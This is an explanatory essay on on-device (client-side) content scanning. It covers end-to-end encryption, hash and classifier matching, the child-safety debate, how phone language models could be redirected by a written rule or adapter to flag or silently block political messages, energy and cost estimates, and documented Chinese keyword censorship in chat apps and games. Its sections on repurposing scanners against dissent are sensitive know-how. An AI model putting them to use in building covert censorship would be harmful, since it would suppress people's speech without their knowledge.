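# On-device AI scanning and the pre-emptive suppression of dissent

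## What is on-device scanning, and how could it control what people say?

On-device scanning, also called client-side scanning, is the automatic inspection of content on a person's own phone or computer, before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. The software checks what the owner writes, photographs, receives or stores against a target list of digital fingerprints, keywords or written rules. When it finds a match, it can warn the owner, block the content from being sent, or report it. Governments and child-protection organisations have promoted the technique mainly as a way to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in encrypted messaging services, where the company carrying the messages cannot read them. But the same technique would work on any other material the target list covered, such as a protest leaflet or a call to strike.

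### The path of a message

Suppose someone types "Meet at the square at six" into a messaging app. The keyboard, which on many phones is a separate program and sometimes comes from a different company than the app, receives every letter in readable form. The app gets the text next and may process it before sending it. For example, if a message contains a link, WhatsApp fetches the page's title and thumbnail to build a preview. The operating system runs underneath both programs and draws the words on the screen. The app encrypts the message only after these steps, scrambling it so that only the recipient's secret key can restore it.

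The company's server cannot read the message. In WhatsApp and Signal, the server does little more than pass encrypted messages along, as *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) explains. Once the recipient's phone decrypts the message, the recipient's app and operating system can read it, and so can some of the AI features that Apple and Samsung now build into their devices. Linked laptops and tablets can read it too, because each has its own keys and receives its own copy. The sender's phone also sends copies to the sender's other devices, so if both people use a phone and a laptop, four machines hold the message in readable form.

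This arrangement is called end-to-end encryption, and it protects more than most users suppose. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, explain that outsiders must be unable to learn anything about the content, even its first letter or whether it contains a given word. Formally, an attacker who knows the length of a message cannot guess any function of its content noticeably better than by chance. Whether the message matches the target list is one such function, so a scanner that sends the company a yes or a no reveals something that end-to-end encryption is supposed to protect, even if the cipher itself is untouched.

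### Why the demand moved to the device

Companies used to scan messages and pictures on their servers, where the content was readable and computing power was plentiful. Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on moderating encrypted services, trace the practice to the early 2000s, when the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) began to collect fingerprints of known abuse images. A server that holds only encrypted data can't check it against those fingerprints. In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, complained that investigators were "going dark", and for some years the debate was mostly about how police could get at the contents of locked devices. The debate shifted in 2021, when an academic group and a team at Apple separately proposed ways to report only the pictures that matched a list and leave the rest private. Because encryption left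 content readable only on users' devices, those devices had to take part in the check.

The demand grew stronger when Meta began encrypting Facebook Messenger in December 2023. NCMEC counted 36.2 million incidents of suspected child exploitation that year and 29.2 million the next, a fall of 19%, the NZ Herald reported. The comparison accounts for a change in how companies bundle their reports. NCMEC told a US Senate committee that Facebook's encryption was the "likeliest factor" in the drop. The number of reports depends on what companies look for as well as what offenders do, so the drop does not show that abuse declined.

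### Hashes and classifiers

Scanners have two main ways of recognising things. The older one is the hash, a short string of bits computed from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or re-encodes a picture. In a common design the scanner computes the hash h(x) of the user's picture, counts the bits in which it differs from a listed hash h(y), and declares a match if that distance is no greater than a threshold t:

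d(h(x), h(y)) ≤ t

A higher threshold catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that look similar. In *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia*, Chen, Gan and Yu (2024) call the ability to recognize altered copies robustness and the ability to tell different pictures apart discrimination, and note that improving one generally weakens the other.

Fingerprints exist for text, audio and video as well as images, so a list could include the fingerprint of a banned song or a widely forwarded manifesto. But fingerprint matching finds only copies or near copies of items already on the list. It will miss a new photograph of a demonstration or a paraphrase of the manifesto.

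A classifier is a model trained on examples of targeted and innocent material to judge whether content belongs to a category, including content that nobody has seen before. Political conversation rarely repeats itself word for word, so a censor would need a classifier, or at least a list of keywords, to scan it. Keyword lists are crude because they also catch innocent people. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) mentions a Europol list of some 5,000 words for drugs and guns, and notes that on ordinary phones it would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. The paper also describes determining topic and intent in large amounts of text as a hard problem. That was a fair judgement in 2021, before phone makers began to ship language models on their devices. But a classifier's boundary is still hard to inspect, because nobody can write out everything it will flag, in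 the way that a curator can go through the images behind a hash list.

### From the target list to the match

Abelson and colleagues set out the working of a scanner in six steps, here slightly simplified:

1. The company that runs the scanner chooses a matching method and gives it to a curator, the organisation that keeps the targeted material.
2. The curator returns a list of hashes. For a classifier, the curator trains the model on its material instead.
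3. The company builds the list or model into its software, and devices install it with an ordinary update.
4. The scanner checks content on the device. Suspect items probably go through a second automated check on a server, and then perhaps to a human reviewer.
5. Depending on the material and the local law, the company may report confirmed matches to the police.
6. The curator revises the list from time to time, and the company pushes the new version to devices.

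Bodies such as NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, curate the lists used to detect CSAM. The IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) describes how its analysts search the web and take reports from the public, the police and children. At least two people review each image against UK criminal law before its hash goes on the list. The company can store the finished list on the phone, split it between the phone and a server, or keep it on a server that returns "match" or "no match" without access to the file.

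Whoever controls the second and sixth steps decides what the scanner looks for, and the phone's owner cannot easily check what that is. Curators keep CSAM hashes secret so that offenders cannot test their files against them, but this secrecy also prevents users from knowing whether the list includes anything besides abuse images. Abelson and colleagues expect that curators might have to issue updates daily in a contest like the one over email spam. Updates that target a new protest slogan could reach phones on the same schedule.

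### What follows a match

The effect of scanning on speech depends on what happens after a message is detected, because detection alone changes nothing for the sender. The possible responses differ in whether the message is delivered and who finds out about it.

| Response | Does the message arrive? | Who learns of the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the user | Yes, if the user goes ahead | The user |
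| Block openly | No | The user |
| Block silently | No | Nobody |
| Rewrite | In altered form | Perhaps nobody |
| Report | It can | A company, a parent or the state |

Some of these are already in use. WhatsApp warns users about suspicious links, and Instagram blurs nude images on the phones of under-18s. The IWF wants "upload prevention", in which the phone refuses to send a file that matches the list. Silent blocking would be hard to notice. WhatsApp and Signal show a second tick when the recipient's device has decrypted a message, so a blocked message would never get its second tick, just as when the recipient's phone is off. Rewriting would be even harder to detect, because encryption lets the recipient discover changes made in transit but not a word that software swaps before the message is encrypted.

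Defenders of upload prevention stress that the platform never sees the message, which is true of designs that only block. Scheffler and Mayer use the term "full client privacy" for schemes in which neither the company nor any third party learns anything new from the detection or the response. This addresses surveillance but not censorship, since a phone that silently discarded every message about a banned demonstration would also have full client privacy. Whether such a system censors depends on its list of blocked content. A list confined to verified abuse images would suppress nothing that a defender of free speech would want to save.

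The privacy of a purely local scanner is also easy to undo. Scheffler and Mayer warn that a small change to the code on the phone could make it send its detections to a server. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023), in *When PETs misbehave*, observe that if a scanner that reports detections works as intended, the government can infer from the absence of a report that a device holds nothing on the list. The state then learns something about every citizen's phone without a warrant from a judge.

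What a scanner can read also depends on where it runs. iOS and Android prevent apps from reading one another's storage and memory, so a scanner inside one messaging app covers only that app, and a user who distrusts it can move to another. A scanner in the operating system could reach every app on the phone, as well as photographs and private notes that the owner never meant to send. A scanner in a keyboard could read what people type in many apps, but not what they receive.

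Blocking at any of these places makes pre-emptive suppression possible, which means preventing speech or organisation before it reaches others. Deletion comes later, when some people have already read the post and may have copied it, and the gap it leaves can attract attention. Punishment comes later still and usually needs an accused person and a stated offence. A message stopped on the sender's phone has had no readers, and if the block is silent, people have no event to protest against or appeal. Official terms can blur the difference between deleting content and blocking it beforehand. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, defines "content removal" to cover both taking content off a service and preventing its publication.

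### The child-protection case and its critics

The case for scanning starts from the scale of online child sexual abuse. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Raw totals overstate the number of usable leads, and British figures better show what the reports achieve. Levy and Robinson's *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) says the UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 industry reports in 2021 and passed 20,038 to investigators. That year, such reports led to more than 6,500 arrests or voluntary interviews and the safeguarding of over 8,700 children, though the data do not show which reports were decisive. The IWF adds that victims are harmed again each time an image is shared.

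Levy and Robinson were technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and at GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They complain that critics consider only offenders sharing known images, and describe seven kinds of harm, including grooming, live-streamed abuse and images that teenagers send each other. Against grooming, they suggest a language model that runs entirely on the child's device, warns the child when a conversation becomes dangerous, and encourages a report to a human moderator. The child is unlikely to disable the scanner, though an offender might disable one on his own phone. They found no reason why on-device scanning could not be safe in many situations. The UK government's *End to end encryption and child safety* likewise asks companies to add safety measures and says they may keep encrypting.

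*Bugs in our Pockets* is the best-known statement of the opposing case. Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two founders of modern cryptography, and they wrote it soon after Apple announced a plan to scan for CSAM on iPhones. They argue that on-device scanning neither reliably prevents crime nor prevents surveillance. Encrypting a message in transit does little to keep it private, they say, if software has already searched it. Because the search covers everybody, without a warrant or any individual suspicion, they class it as bulk interception and want the law to treat it like wiretapping. Unlike a wiretap, it can also search files that would never have left the device.

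The earlier version of *Bugs in our pockets* adds that a scanner on every phone gives more people a chance to abuse it, including governments that extend the list of what it searches for, hackers, corrupt insiders and controlling partners. Offenders who understand the system can evade it. The paper looked for a design that would substantially help the police without undue risk to law-abiding people, and found none. The journal version (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion and notes that Apple appears to have dropped the most ambitious parts of its plan. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which gives long-range technical direction to the internet's standards, also opposed mandatory scanning, declaring that there is "no technical way to limit the scope and intent of scanning" (IAB, 2023).

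Much of the dispute is over whether on-device scanning is comparable to antivirus software. In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026), the IWF's technology chief, argues that people already accept programs that check files against lists of known threats, and that detecting CSAM rests on the same principle. Abelson and colleagues reply that antivirus software protects the device's owner, while a scanner acts against the owner. This objection is weaker against the grooming warning, which serves the child who holds the phone. It does apply to upload prevention, which has to be defended on the ground that the sender has no right to share such images. Most people would agree with that defence. In the IWF's *High public concern at spread of child sexual abuse images and videos*, 88% of the British adults surveyed wanted the government to require upload prevention. The question covered only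 abuse images, so the result does not show support for scanning political speech.

Both sides accept that a scanner built to find child abuse images could look for other things. Levy and Robinson think this "mission creep" is relatively simple to fix if child-protection organisations agree on a common list of images and use cryptography and audits to show that it contains only abuse images. Abelson and colleagues argue that only policy decisions limit the scanner to such images, and that a software update would be enough to extend it to text. Levy and Robinson themselves expect the legal and policy problems to be harder than the technical ones.

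## What can a model on a phone recognise, and what would it cost to scan everyone?

A software update could extend a scanner from abuse images to text, but it would help a censor little unless the phone could distinguish a call to protest from a dinner invitation. Many expensive phones now include general-purpose language models, and some of these phones' built-in features already interpret private conversations.

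### The models inside phones

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. The largest models need data centres, but by 2026 flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Engineers make the models fit by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. A model with 4 billion parameters then takes up about 2 gigabytes, and one with 1 billion about half a gigabyte. Anyone can download open models in this range, such as the 1 and 3 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2.

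Apple and Google build models of this kind into their operating systems. Apple has one with 3 billion parameters and, for its most capable devices, another with 20 billion. The larger model stays mostly in flash storage, and the phone loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters each request needs. Google's model is Gemini Nano. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AI Core Developer Preview* describes the fourth generation, which developers could first try in that preview. It handles text, images and sound and supports more than 140 languages.

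Language models on phones read text much faster than they write it. This suits scanning, because a scanner has to read the whole message but write only a one-word verdict. Google (2025) measured the third generation of Gemini Nano reading 940 tokens a second on a Pixel 10 Pro. At that speed, reading a 30-token message and 200 tokens of instructions takes about a quarter of a second.

Phones also contain many smaller models that each do one job. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, counted 320 model files on a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. The models' jobs include ranking search results, recognising text in pictures and sorting text messages. The classifiers that sort messages took between 13 and 52 milliseconds each. Apple updates some of its models only with the operating system but delivers others as separate downloads, so it already has a way to install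 a new classifier without releasing a new version of iOS.

### Features that already inspect content

Apple's Communication Safety checks photos and videos on children's devices. If it detects nudity, it blurs the picture, warns the child and offers help, and a child under 13 may need a parent's passcode to continue. It covers Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime, shared albums and pictures the child selects to share in some other apps. Apple turns it on by default for under-18s and receives no notice of what it detects. With iOS 27, the company added gore and violence to the categories it detects.

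Google Messages has a similar feature, Sensitive Content Warnings. Droid Life's *Google Messages Gets 'Sensitive Content' Warnings for Nudes, More Scam Protections* explains that the feature blurs incoming nude images and also steps in when someone is about to send or forward one. Android Central's *Google Messages now has smarter detection to tackle tricky scam messages* reports that it is on by default for under-18s, while adults have to opt in.

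The feature closest to political scanning is Google's Scam Detection, because it has to interpret what people say to each other. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes using the company's on-device Gemini model to catch fraudulent job offers and romance scams, in which a swindler builds trust over a long exchange and no single message looks suspicious. That version runs on the latest flagship Android phones in the United States, Canada and Britain. Simpler versions cover text messages in more than 20 countries. Google also offers the feature for phone calls, where it is off by default and never applies to calls with the owner's contacts. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* says that Gemini Nano did better than the company's other models in tests on calls. Google's *Use Scam Detection* warns that the feature is "not 100% accurate".

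HarmBlock, from the British company SafeToNet, works in the operating system and checks images when they appear on the screen, when they are in storage, and when the owner broadcasts them, a co-founder told TechRadar (*A spy in your pocket?*, 2026). It can therefore block a nude picture inside an encrypted app such as WhatsApp. The British government demanded this kind of blocking from Apple and Google in June 2026. The model takes up less than 40 megabytes, about a fiftieth of the size of a 4-billion-parameter language model.

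SafeToNet publishes unusually full figures for HarmBlock. Its *How HarmBlock Works* reports that, on the company's own benchmark, the model classified 97.78% of images correctly, caught 92.78% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 0.54% of the innocent ones. These figures imply that about a quarter of the test images were harmful, a far higher share than on an ordinary child's phone, so the overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often a real alert would be right. *How accurate is HarmBlock AI?*, from HMD, which sells a children's phone with HarmBlock, gives a lower figure of up to 95%, based on user testing. During development, the model sometimes flagged pigs and hairless animals. SafeToNet also chose to accept some over-blocking, and its *Accuracy, Mistakes, and Borderline Content* lists swimwear and underwear among the images the software may block.

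### From a keyword list to a written rule

A keyword filter that blocked the message "Meet at the square at six" would also block many ordinary appointments. "Usual place after work, bring candles" would be even harder to catch with a keyword list. A language model can use earlier messages in the conversation to work out what the meeting is for. It can also recognise a paraphrase that nobody has used before, because it responds to the combined meaning of the words.

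A language model is also easy to redirect. To make an ordinary classifier look for something new, its maker has to collect and label examples and retrain it, but a language model can work from a description in plain language. One of Google's sample prompts for app developers instructs the model to check whether a comment meets community guidelines, and lists profanity, derogatory language and hate speech as reasons to flag it. A developer could replace that list with "calls to strike, criticism of the president" in a few seconds. The model would start applying the new rule immediately, though it might do so less reliably than the old one.

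There is some evidence that small models can work from instructions alone. Cohen (2025), in *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis*, ran models of 2 to 8 billion parameters inside a web browser and asked them whether web pages were malicious. The models had no training for the task, and Cohen reports high accuracy even from compact ones. However, malicious pages leave technical traces that political messages do not, such as disguised code and hidden network requests, and Cohen's system collected these and put them in the prompt.

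If instructions are not enough, the maker can add a LoRA adapter, a small file that adjusts a model for one task without replacing the rest of it. Google already trains adapters for particular Gemini Nano features. A government that wanted to detect calls to strike more accurately would need to train an adapter on examples of them, and phones could download it much as they download other model updates.

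A written rule can also describe material that nobody has produced yet, whereas the curator of a hash list needs a copy of a picture or leaflet before adding its fingerprint. An official who expects trouble on an anniversary could write a rule the week before.

### The cost of reading every message

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter and each token it reads. With N parameters and T tokens:

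operations ≈ 2 × N × T

Suppose a person sends 50 messages a day and the scanner reads 230 tokens for each, including instructions. A model with 1 billion parameters needs about 2.3 × 10¹³ operations to read those 11,500 tokens. Both the number of messages and their length are assumptions. Energy use rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so scanning 500 messages a day would take ten times as much energy.

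The energy an operation takes depends on the chip. Bryngelson (2026), in *A predictive, per-engine energy roofline of the Apple Neural Engine*, measured the part of Apple's chips specialised for AI. On a recent MacBook Pro, it reached up to 0.87 × 10¹² operations per joule on large matrix multiplications, the main work of a language model, and 1.37 × 10¹² on the type of operation common in image recognition. At a round 10¹² operations per joule, scanning the day's messages would take 23 joules. A 15 watt-hour phone battery holds 54,000 joules, so the scanner would use about 0.04% of a charge.

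That is an ideal case, since real software rarely keeps a chip working at its peak. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used by models on flagship Android phones, running either on the main processor or on the neural processing unit (NPU), the phone's AI chip. The table applies their results, and one much less favourable measurement, to the same 11,500 tokens.

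| Model and hardware | Energy per token read | A day's messages | Share of a 15 Wh battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, ideal case | 2 mJ | 23 J | 0.04% |
| 1 billion, NPU, efficient software | 3.2–4.4 mJ | 37–51 J | 0.07–0.09% |
| 3 billion, NPU, efficient software | 7.4–13 mJ | 85–150 J | 0.2–0.3% |
| 1 billion, main processor | 9–28 mJ | 100–322 J | 0.2–0.6% |
| 1.5 billion, Galaxy S24 Ultra under sustained load | 146 mJ | 1,680 J | 3% |

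The last row is best read as an upper limit, because it comes from *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), whose test used software that handled long prompts slowly. The other rows need a small addition for writing the verdicts. Cai and colleagues found that the smallest model used 63 to 300 millijoules per output token on the NPU, many times more than per input token. At that rate, 50 one-token verdicts would add 3 to 15 joules. A scanner that explained its decisions in full sentences would use much more energy.

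Few people would notice a loss of 0.1% of their battery. The highest of these estimates for the 1-billion-parameter model with efficient software on the NPU is 66 joules a day, including the verdicts. If a billion phones each used that much, they would together draw less than one megawatt on average. The phones' owners would pay for the electricity, and the government that ordered the scanning would not have to buy any servers for it.

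### The cost of watching the screen

Watching everything that appears on the screen takes far more energy. One image per second over four hours of use makes 14,400 images. If each takes 500 tokens, instructions included, the same 1-billion-parameter model has to process 7.2 million tokens, which takes 1.44 × 10¹⁶ operations. Even at the ideal 10¹² operations per joule, that uses 14,400 joules, or 27% of the battery. At the energy per token that Cai and colleagues measured on the NPU, it uses between 43% and 59% of the battery, not counting the energy needed to turn each image into tokens.

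Speed would be a problem as well. By Google's figures, a Pixel 9 Pro needed 0.8 seconds to encode one image and then read 510 tokens a second, so it would take about 1.8 seconds per image and fall steadily behind. Google says in *The Pixel 11 series* that its latest chip and model do AI tasks up to 3.5 times faster and with up to 3.5 times less energy. Even with that gain, constant screen reading would still be one of the most demanding tasks a phone did all day.

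Small classifiers make scanning practical. In SafeToNet's tests, HarmBlock took about 185 milliseconds to capture an image and reach a decision on a low-end processor. At that speed, 14,400 images take 44 minutes of processor time. If the processor draws 2 watts, which is a low assumption for a flagship, this uses about 10% of the battery. SafeToNet has also shown configurations that take around 10 milliseconds, which would reduce battery use to roughly 0.5%, and the software saves more by skipping frames that have barely changed. Journalists who tried HarmBlock on HMD's phone for TechRadar's *'It could change lives'* found that it acted within seconds and sent them back to the previous screen.

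A censor could train a classifier of this size to spot a banned flag or a caricature of the president. The operating system already has the text it draws on the screen, so a scanner at that level could look for written dissent without analysing screenshots. It could pass the text straight to a language model, at the lower cost of reading messages.

### Was computing power ever the obstacle?

A government could also do the same reading on servers. If a data-centre chip sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, a cautious assumption for current hardware, it would process one person's daily messages in 0.23 seconds. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a year of scanning would cost about 5 cents per person. China had 1.05 billion internet users in 2023, and scanning all of them would take about 2,800 such chips and cost about $49 million a year.

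That is very little compared with what China already spends on internal security. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that the country spent $198.5 billion on "stability maintenance" in 2019. Scanning would cost about one four-thousandth of that. Even if chips cost ten times as much as assumed here, the expense would not deter a government that wanted the system.

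Governments have not needed to scan messages on the phone where a company can already read them. In September 2025, a microphone at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law recounts that a user of WeChat, which has no end-to-end encryption, then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message appeared in the desktop app but vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it.

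A censor can't read end-to-end encrypted messages on a server, however much it spends. A note that stays on the phone, a draft its author deletes, or a picture sent directly between nearby phones by AirDrop never reaches a server at all. Apple's Communication Safety already checks AirDrop transfers for nudity. On-device scanning therefore gives a censor access to material that was out of reach, which matters more than any saving on servers.

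Language models do remove a different expense, the labour of reading. At the rate assumed above, China's internet users would send 52 billion messages a day. If a filter passed one in a thousand to human reviewers, and each reviewer checked a thousand a day, the censors would need 52,000 reviewers. A model that blocked messages without human review would need no reviewers, but its mistakes would go uncorrected. Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced China's overall spending on control. Platforms there still use AI for a first pass and leave ambiguous cases to people.

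### How well can models recognise dissent?

High accuracy on images tells us little about how well a model would recognise political speech, because nudity looks much the same under any government, while what counts as dissent depends on who is in power and what they have done recently. Even within child protection, a narrow category is harder to detect than a broad one. SafeToNet reports that when the Internet Watch Foundation tested HarmBlock on illegal material, the model's most protective setting classed the whole sample as harmful content, but a second stage identified only about 80% as abuse imagery specifically. A phone might likewise be better at recognising that a message is about politics than at telling whether it supports the government.

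Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, argues that repression makes dissent harder to detect. A classifier learns from examples, but people who fear punishment keep quiet or use puns and coded expressions. The censor's training data therefore contain little open dissent, and the model learns a distorted picture of it. Scholars call this the "authoritarian data problem". Posts from freer platforms abroad can supply some of the missing examples, but people on X write about Chinese politics differently from people on Weibo. Law cites simulation studies in which the added data did not make up for the bias in the domestic data. Hiring foreigners to write examples also works badly, because the slang requires close knowledge of the culture.

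The essay gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how large the handicap is. Its argument is strongest for classifiers trained on domestic posts that censors have labelled. A general language model has already learned from text written in many countries, and a censor can describe a forbidden subject to it without having any examples. Once officials had decided to ban jokes about living to 150, one sentence would have been enough to explain the rule, but somebody had to notice the jokes first. A model may also classify a new codeword as an innocent word, which would let people use it until the next update.

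On-device scanning could also ease the censor's shortage of data. Law's argument assumes that people censor themselves before they post, which is true of public platforms. They tend to be franker in private messages and franker still in drafts, and a scanner on the phone can read both. The scanner would have to send some of this text back, but even a small sample would give the censor the candid examples that public platforms no longer supply. Once people knew that their phones were sending back what they wrote, though, many would become as careful in private as they are in public, and the censor would get fewer candid examples.

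A censor may also settle for a crude model. SafeToNet lets its software block some swimwear pictures because it would rather block too much than too little. A government facing a general strike could likewise have phones block every message about the strike, for or against. This is much easier than recognising disloyalty and would interrupt the organisers just as well, though it would also anger people who had nothing to do with them.

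### Old phones, small languages and missing context

Most phones cannot yet run these language models. Jetstream (2026) reports that Gemini Nano was on about 140 million Android devices in April 2026. More than a billion people use Google Messages every day, so even if every one of those devices belonged to a Messages user, at most one user in seven would have Gemini Nano. Cai and colleagues tested only phones with 16 gigabytes of memory, which is more than cheaper phones have. Older phones can run small classifiers, such as those Google uses on them to detect scam calls, but these need training for each new target.

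If only some phones can run the model, groups are less protected than individuals, because every member's phone holds the group's whole conversation. If one phone in seven can run it and those phones are spread at random, a group of 20 people has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That phone could report what the other members said, though it could not stop them from messaging each other.

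Language coverage is uneven too. Apple lists 25 languages for its models, including Arabic, Russian, Turkish and Chinese but not Persian, Burmese, Tibetan or Uyghur. Google's 140 languages include many smaller ones, but a model that supports a language may still miss its slang and political references. Fitting a model onto a phone can also make it worse in any language. Cai and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts text. The 1-billion-parameter Llama scored about 27 with careful software on the main processor and 46 with the fastest software on the NPU. The settings that make scanning fastest can therefore also make it less accurate.

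A scanner that sees one message at a time will miss most of what the message means. "See you there" can be harmless or seditious depending on what came before it. Giving the model 2,000 tokens of earlier conversation with each message would add 100,000 tokens to the number it processes each day. At the NPU's measured rates, that would use another 320 to 440 joules, which still leaves the day's total under 1% of the battery. It is harder to give the model knowledge from outside the chat, such as who the speakers are and what happened in town that morning. For example, when people in China protested against strict COVID measures by holding up blank sheets of paper, a photograph of the sheets meant something only to those who knew about the protest.

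Recognising irony takes the same kind of knowledge. "Our leaders will live for ever" could come from a loyal supporter or from someone mocking Xi's conversation with Putin. A small model might guess which from the tone of the earlier messages, but people who have known each other for years often leave no such clues.

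## Have governments already controlled political speech through people's devices?

Censorship on people's devices began before software could understand irony. A Chinese version of Skype was filtering messages on its users' computers by 2006, and police in Xinjiang later searched more than a million phones for forbidden files. Most of what outsiders know about such systems comes from researchers who reverse-engineered the software. A scanner on a device usually stores its target list there too, so a patient researcher can find, decrypt and read it.

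### Word lists in chat programs

Skype, the internet calling and chat service, advertised end-to-end encryption, and many Chinese democracy activists preferred it to the telephone. In 2005 Skype announced a joint venture with TOM Online, a Chinese wireless company, and the two produced a version for China called TOM-Skype. When human rights groups complained that this version censored text chat, Skype replied that the filter did not affect encryption and that censored messages were "simply discarded and not displayed or transmitted anywhere".

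The claim about discarded messages was false. *Breaching Trust* (Villeneuve, 2008) describes eight TOM-Skype servers that anyone could access, which stored the logs together with the key to decrypt them. The logs for August and September 2008 held 1,045,800 messages, or 166,766 without duplicates, along with usernames, internet addresses and times. Of the 96,499 messages that Villeneuve translated by machine, 16% contained the word "communist" and 7% contained "Falun", from Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Some messages contained only "thank you" or a smiley, so he suspected that the program also targeted particular people. He could not prove that anyone used the logs against dissidents.

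Skype's statement about encryption may still have been narrowly true, because the program could send TOM a copy of a message from the user's own computer without breaking the encryption between the two users.

In *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures*, Knockel, Crandall and Saia report how they decrypted TOM-Skype's word lists in 2011. The program came with a built-in list and downloaded newer ones from TOM's servers. In older versions, the program on the sender's computer blocked any outgoing message that contained a listed word and did not show it in the sender's chat window. It then reported the message, its sender and the time to TOM.

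Some entries targeted gatherings that had not yet happened. "McDonald's in front of Chunxi Road in Chengdu" came from instructions for the "Jasmine" rallies, pro-democracy protests that followed the Arab Spring in early 2011. "Hold a microphone to indicate liberty" came from advice on gestures too ambiguous to get a protester arrested. By blocking such phrases, the program stopped people from telling each other where and how to protest, which is pre-emptive suppression. It is unknown whether this kept anyone from protesting. Knockel and colleagues noticed that the protest documents were rare on the web and conjectured that this was because censorship had worked, but they left the conjecture for others to test.

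A separate list of 158 entries triggered a report without blocking anything. Nearly all of them concerned demolitions in Beijing, where people had reportedly lost their homes to new construction. Someone discussing the demolition of Ling Jing Alley would have seen the conversation continue normally while the program sent copies to TOM.

In *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues tracked the keyword lists of TOM-Skype and another chat program, Sina UC, until January 2013, collecting 4,256 keywords. The lists included code words that people had invented to evade censorship. Those for the Tiananmen Square massacre of 4 June 1989 included "May 35th", Roman numerals and "32x2", which equals 64 (6/4). Updates sometimes came within a day of a sensitive event and sometimes weeks or months later. In September 2012, TOM added keywords about an island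 dispute with Japan but encrypted them in an outdated format that the program could not use. It added them again the next day with the same mistake.

By then, newer versions of TOM-Skype had almost stopped blocking messages. Their censorship list had shrunk to a single keyword, but the lists that triggered reports remained active. Users can notice when a message is blocked, but they get no sign that a report has been sent in the background.

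TOM-Skype was a small service, with about 2 million daily users. YY, a Chinese video-streaming platform, averaged 117 million monthly users in late 2014. Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, in *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, found that it downloaded three keyword lists to its users' computers:

| YY's list | Response to an outgoing message | Response to an incoming message | Report to a server? |
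|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | None described | Warning about possible fraud | No |
| Normal | Asterisks replace the word | Asterisks replace the word | Yes, when the user tries to send it |
| High | Silent block | The message appears blank | Yes, when the user tries to send it |

Each report contained the sender's ID, the intended recipient's ID, the keyword and the full message. A person could therefore end up in YY's records because of a message they never received. A rival platform, Sina Show, told senders that their blocked messages contained illegal words. Between them, the two programs warned users, blocked messages openly or silently, and sent secret reports. YY also used the same mechanism to censor users and to protect them from swindlers.

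### Who writes the lists?

The evidence suggests that the Chinese government doesn't hand every company the same master list of keywords. TOM-Skype and Sina UC had only 138 keywords in common, or 3.2% of all the keywords Crandall and colleagues collected. Two companies are a small sample, so researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance and censorship, turned to mobile games. Many Chinese games check players' chat and usernames on the phone. A player who tries to register as "Xi Jinping" gets a message to choose another name.

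Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata, in *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*, searched the files of 836 games for sensitive words such as "falun" and programmers' labels such as "blacklist" and "forbid". They found lists of censored keywords in 113 games. In a second sample of 574 games, chosen from popular publishers and developers, they found lists in 129. The lists from both samples contained 183,111 different keywords. They scored how similar each pair of lists was and tested what the similar pairs had in common.

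Games from the same city or of the same genre did not have more similar lists than other games. Games that regulators had approved at about the same time had somewhat similar lists in the first sample but not in the second. Only a shared publisher or developer predicted similarity in both samples, and the correlations were weak (0.15 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match). Still, they suggest that companies compile their own lists, and some companies even added the names of competitors' games.

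The Chinese government keeps control by making companies liable for what users say. *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (Citizen Lab, 2017) explains that game companies must submit their keyword lists to regulators, and can be fined or lose their licences if they break the content rules. The rules forbid content such as "disrupting social order and stability" without defining it, so cautious companies block more than they have to. One of TOM-Skype's surveillance lists contained the words "Chinese person" and "Internet".

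Only a minority of the keywords on the games' lists were political. According to Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, 15% of a random sample of 7,000 keywords were political, 51% concerned social matters such as gambling and illicit goods, and another 7% were names of people, including officials and dissidents. The lists also lacked the references to current events that chat apps were censoring at the time.

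Streaming apps kept up with events better. Citizen Lab tracked three of them and found 19,464 censored keywords between February 2015 and October 2016, the Open Technology Fund reports. The companies often added terms after a sensitive event, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers uncover hidden censorship on Chinese live streaming apps*. Citizen Lab also found that in the days before the thirtieth anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre in 2019, YY added terms about memorials and activism in Hong Kong.

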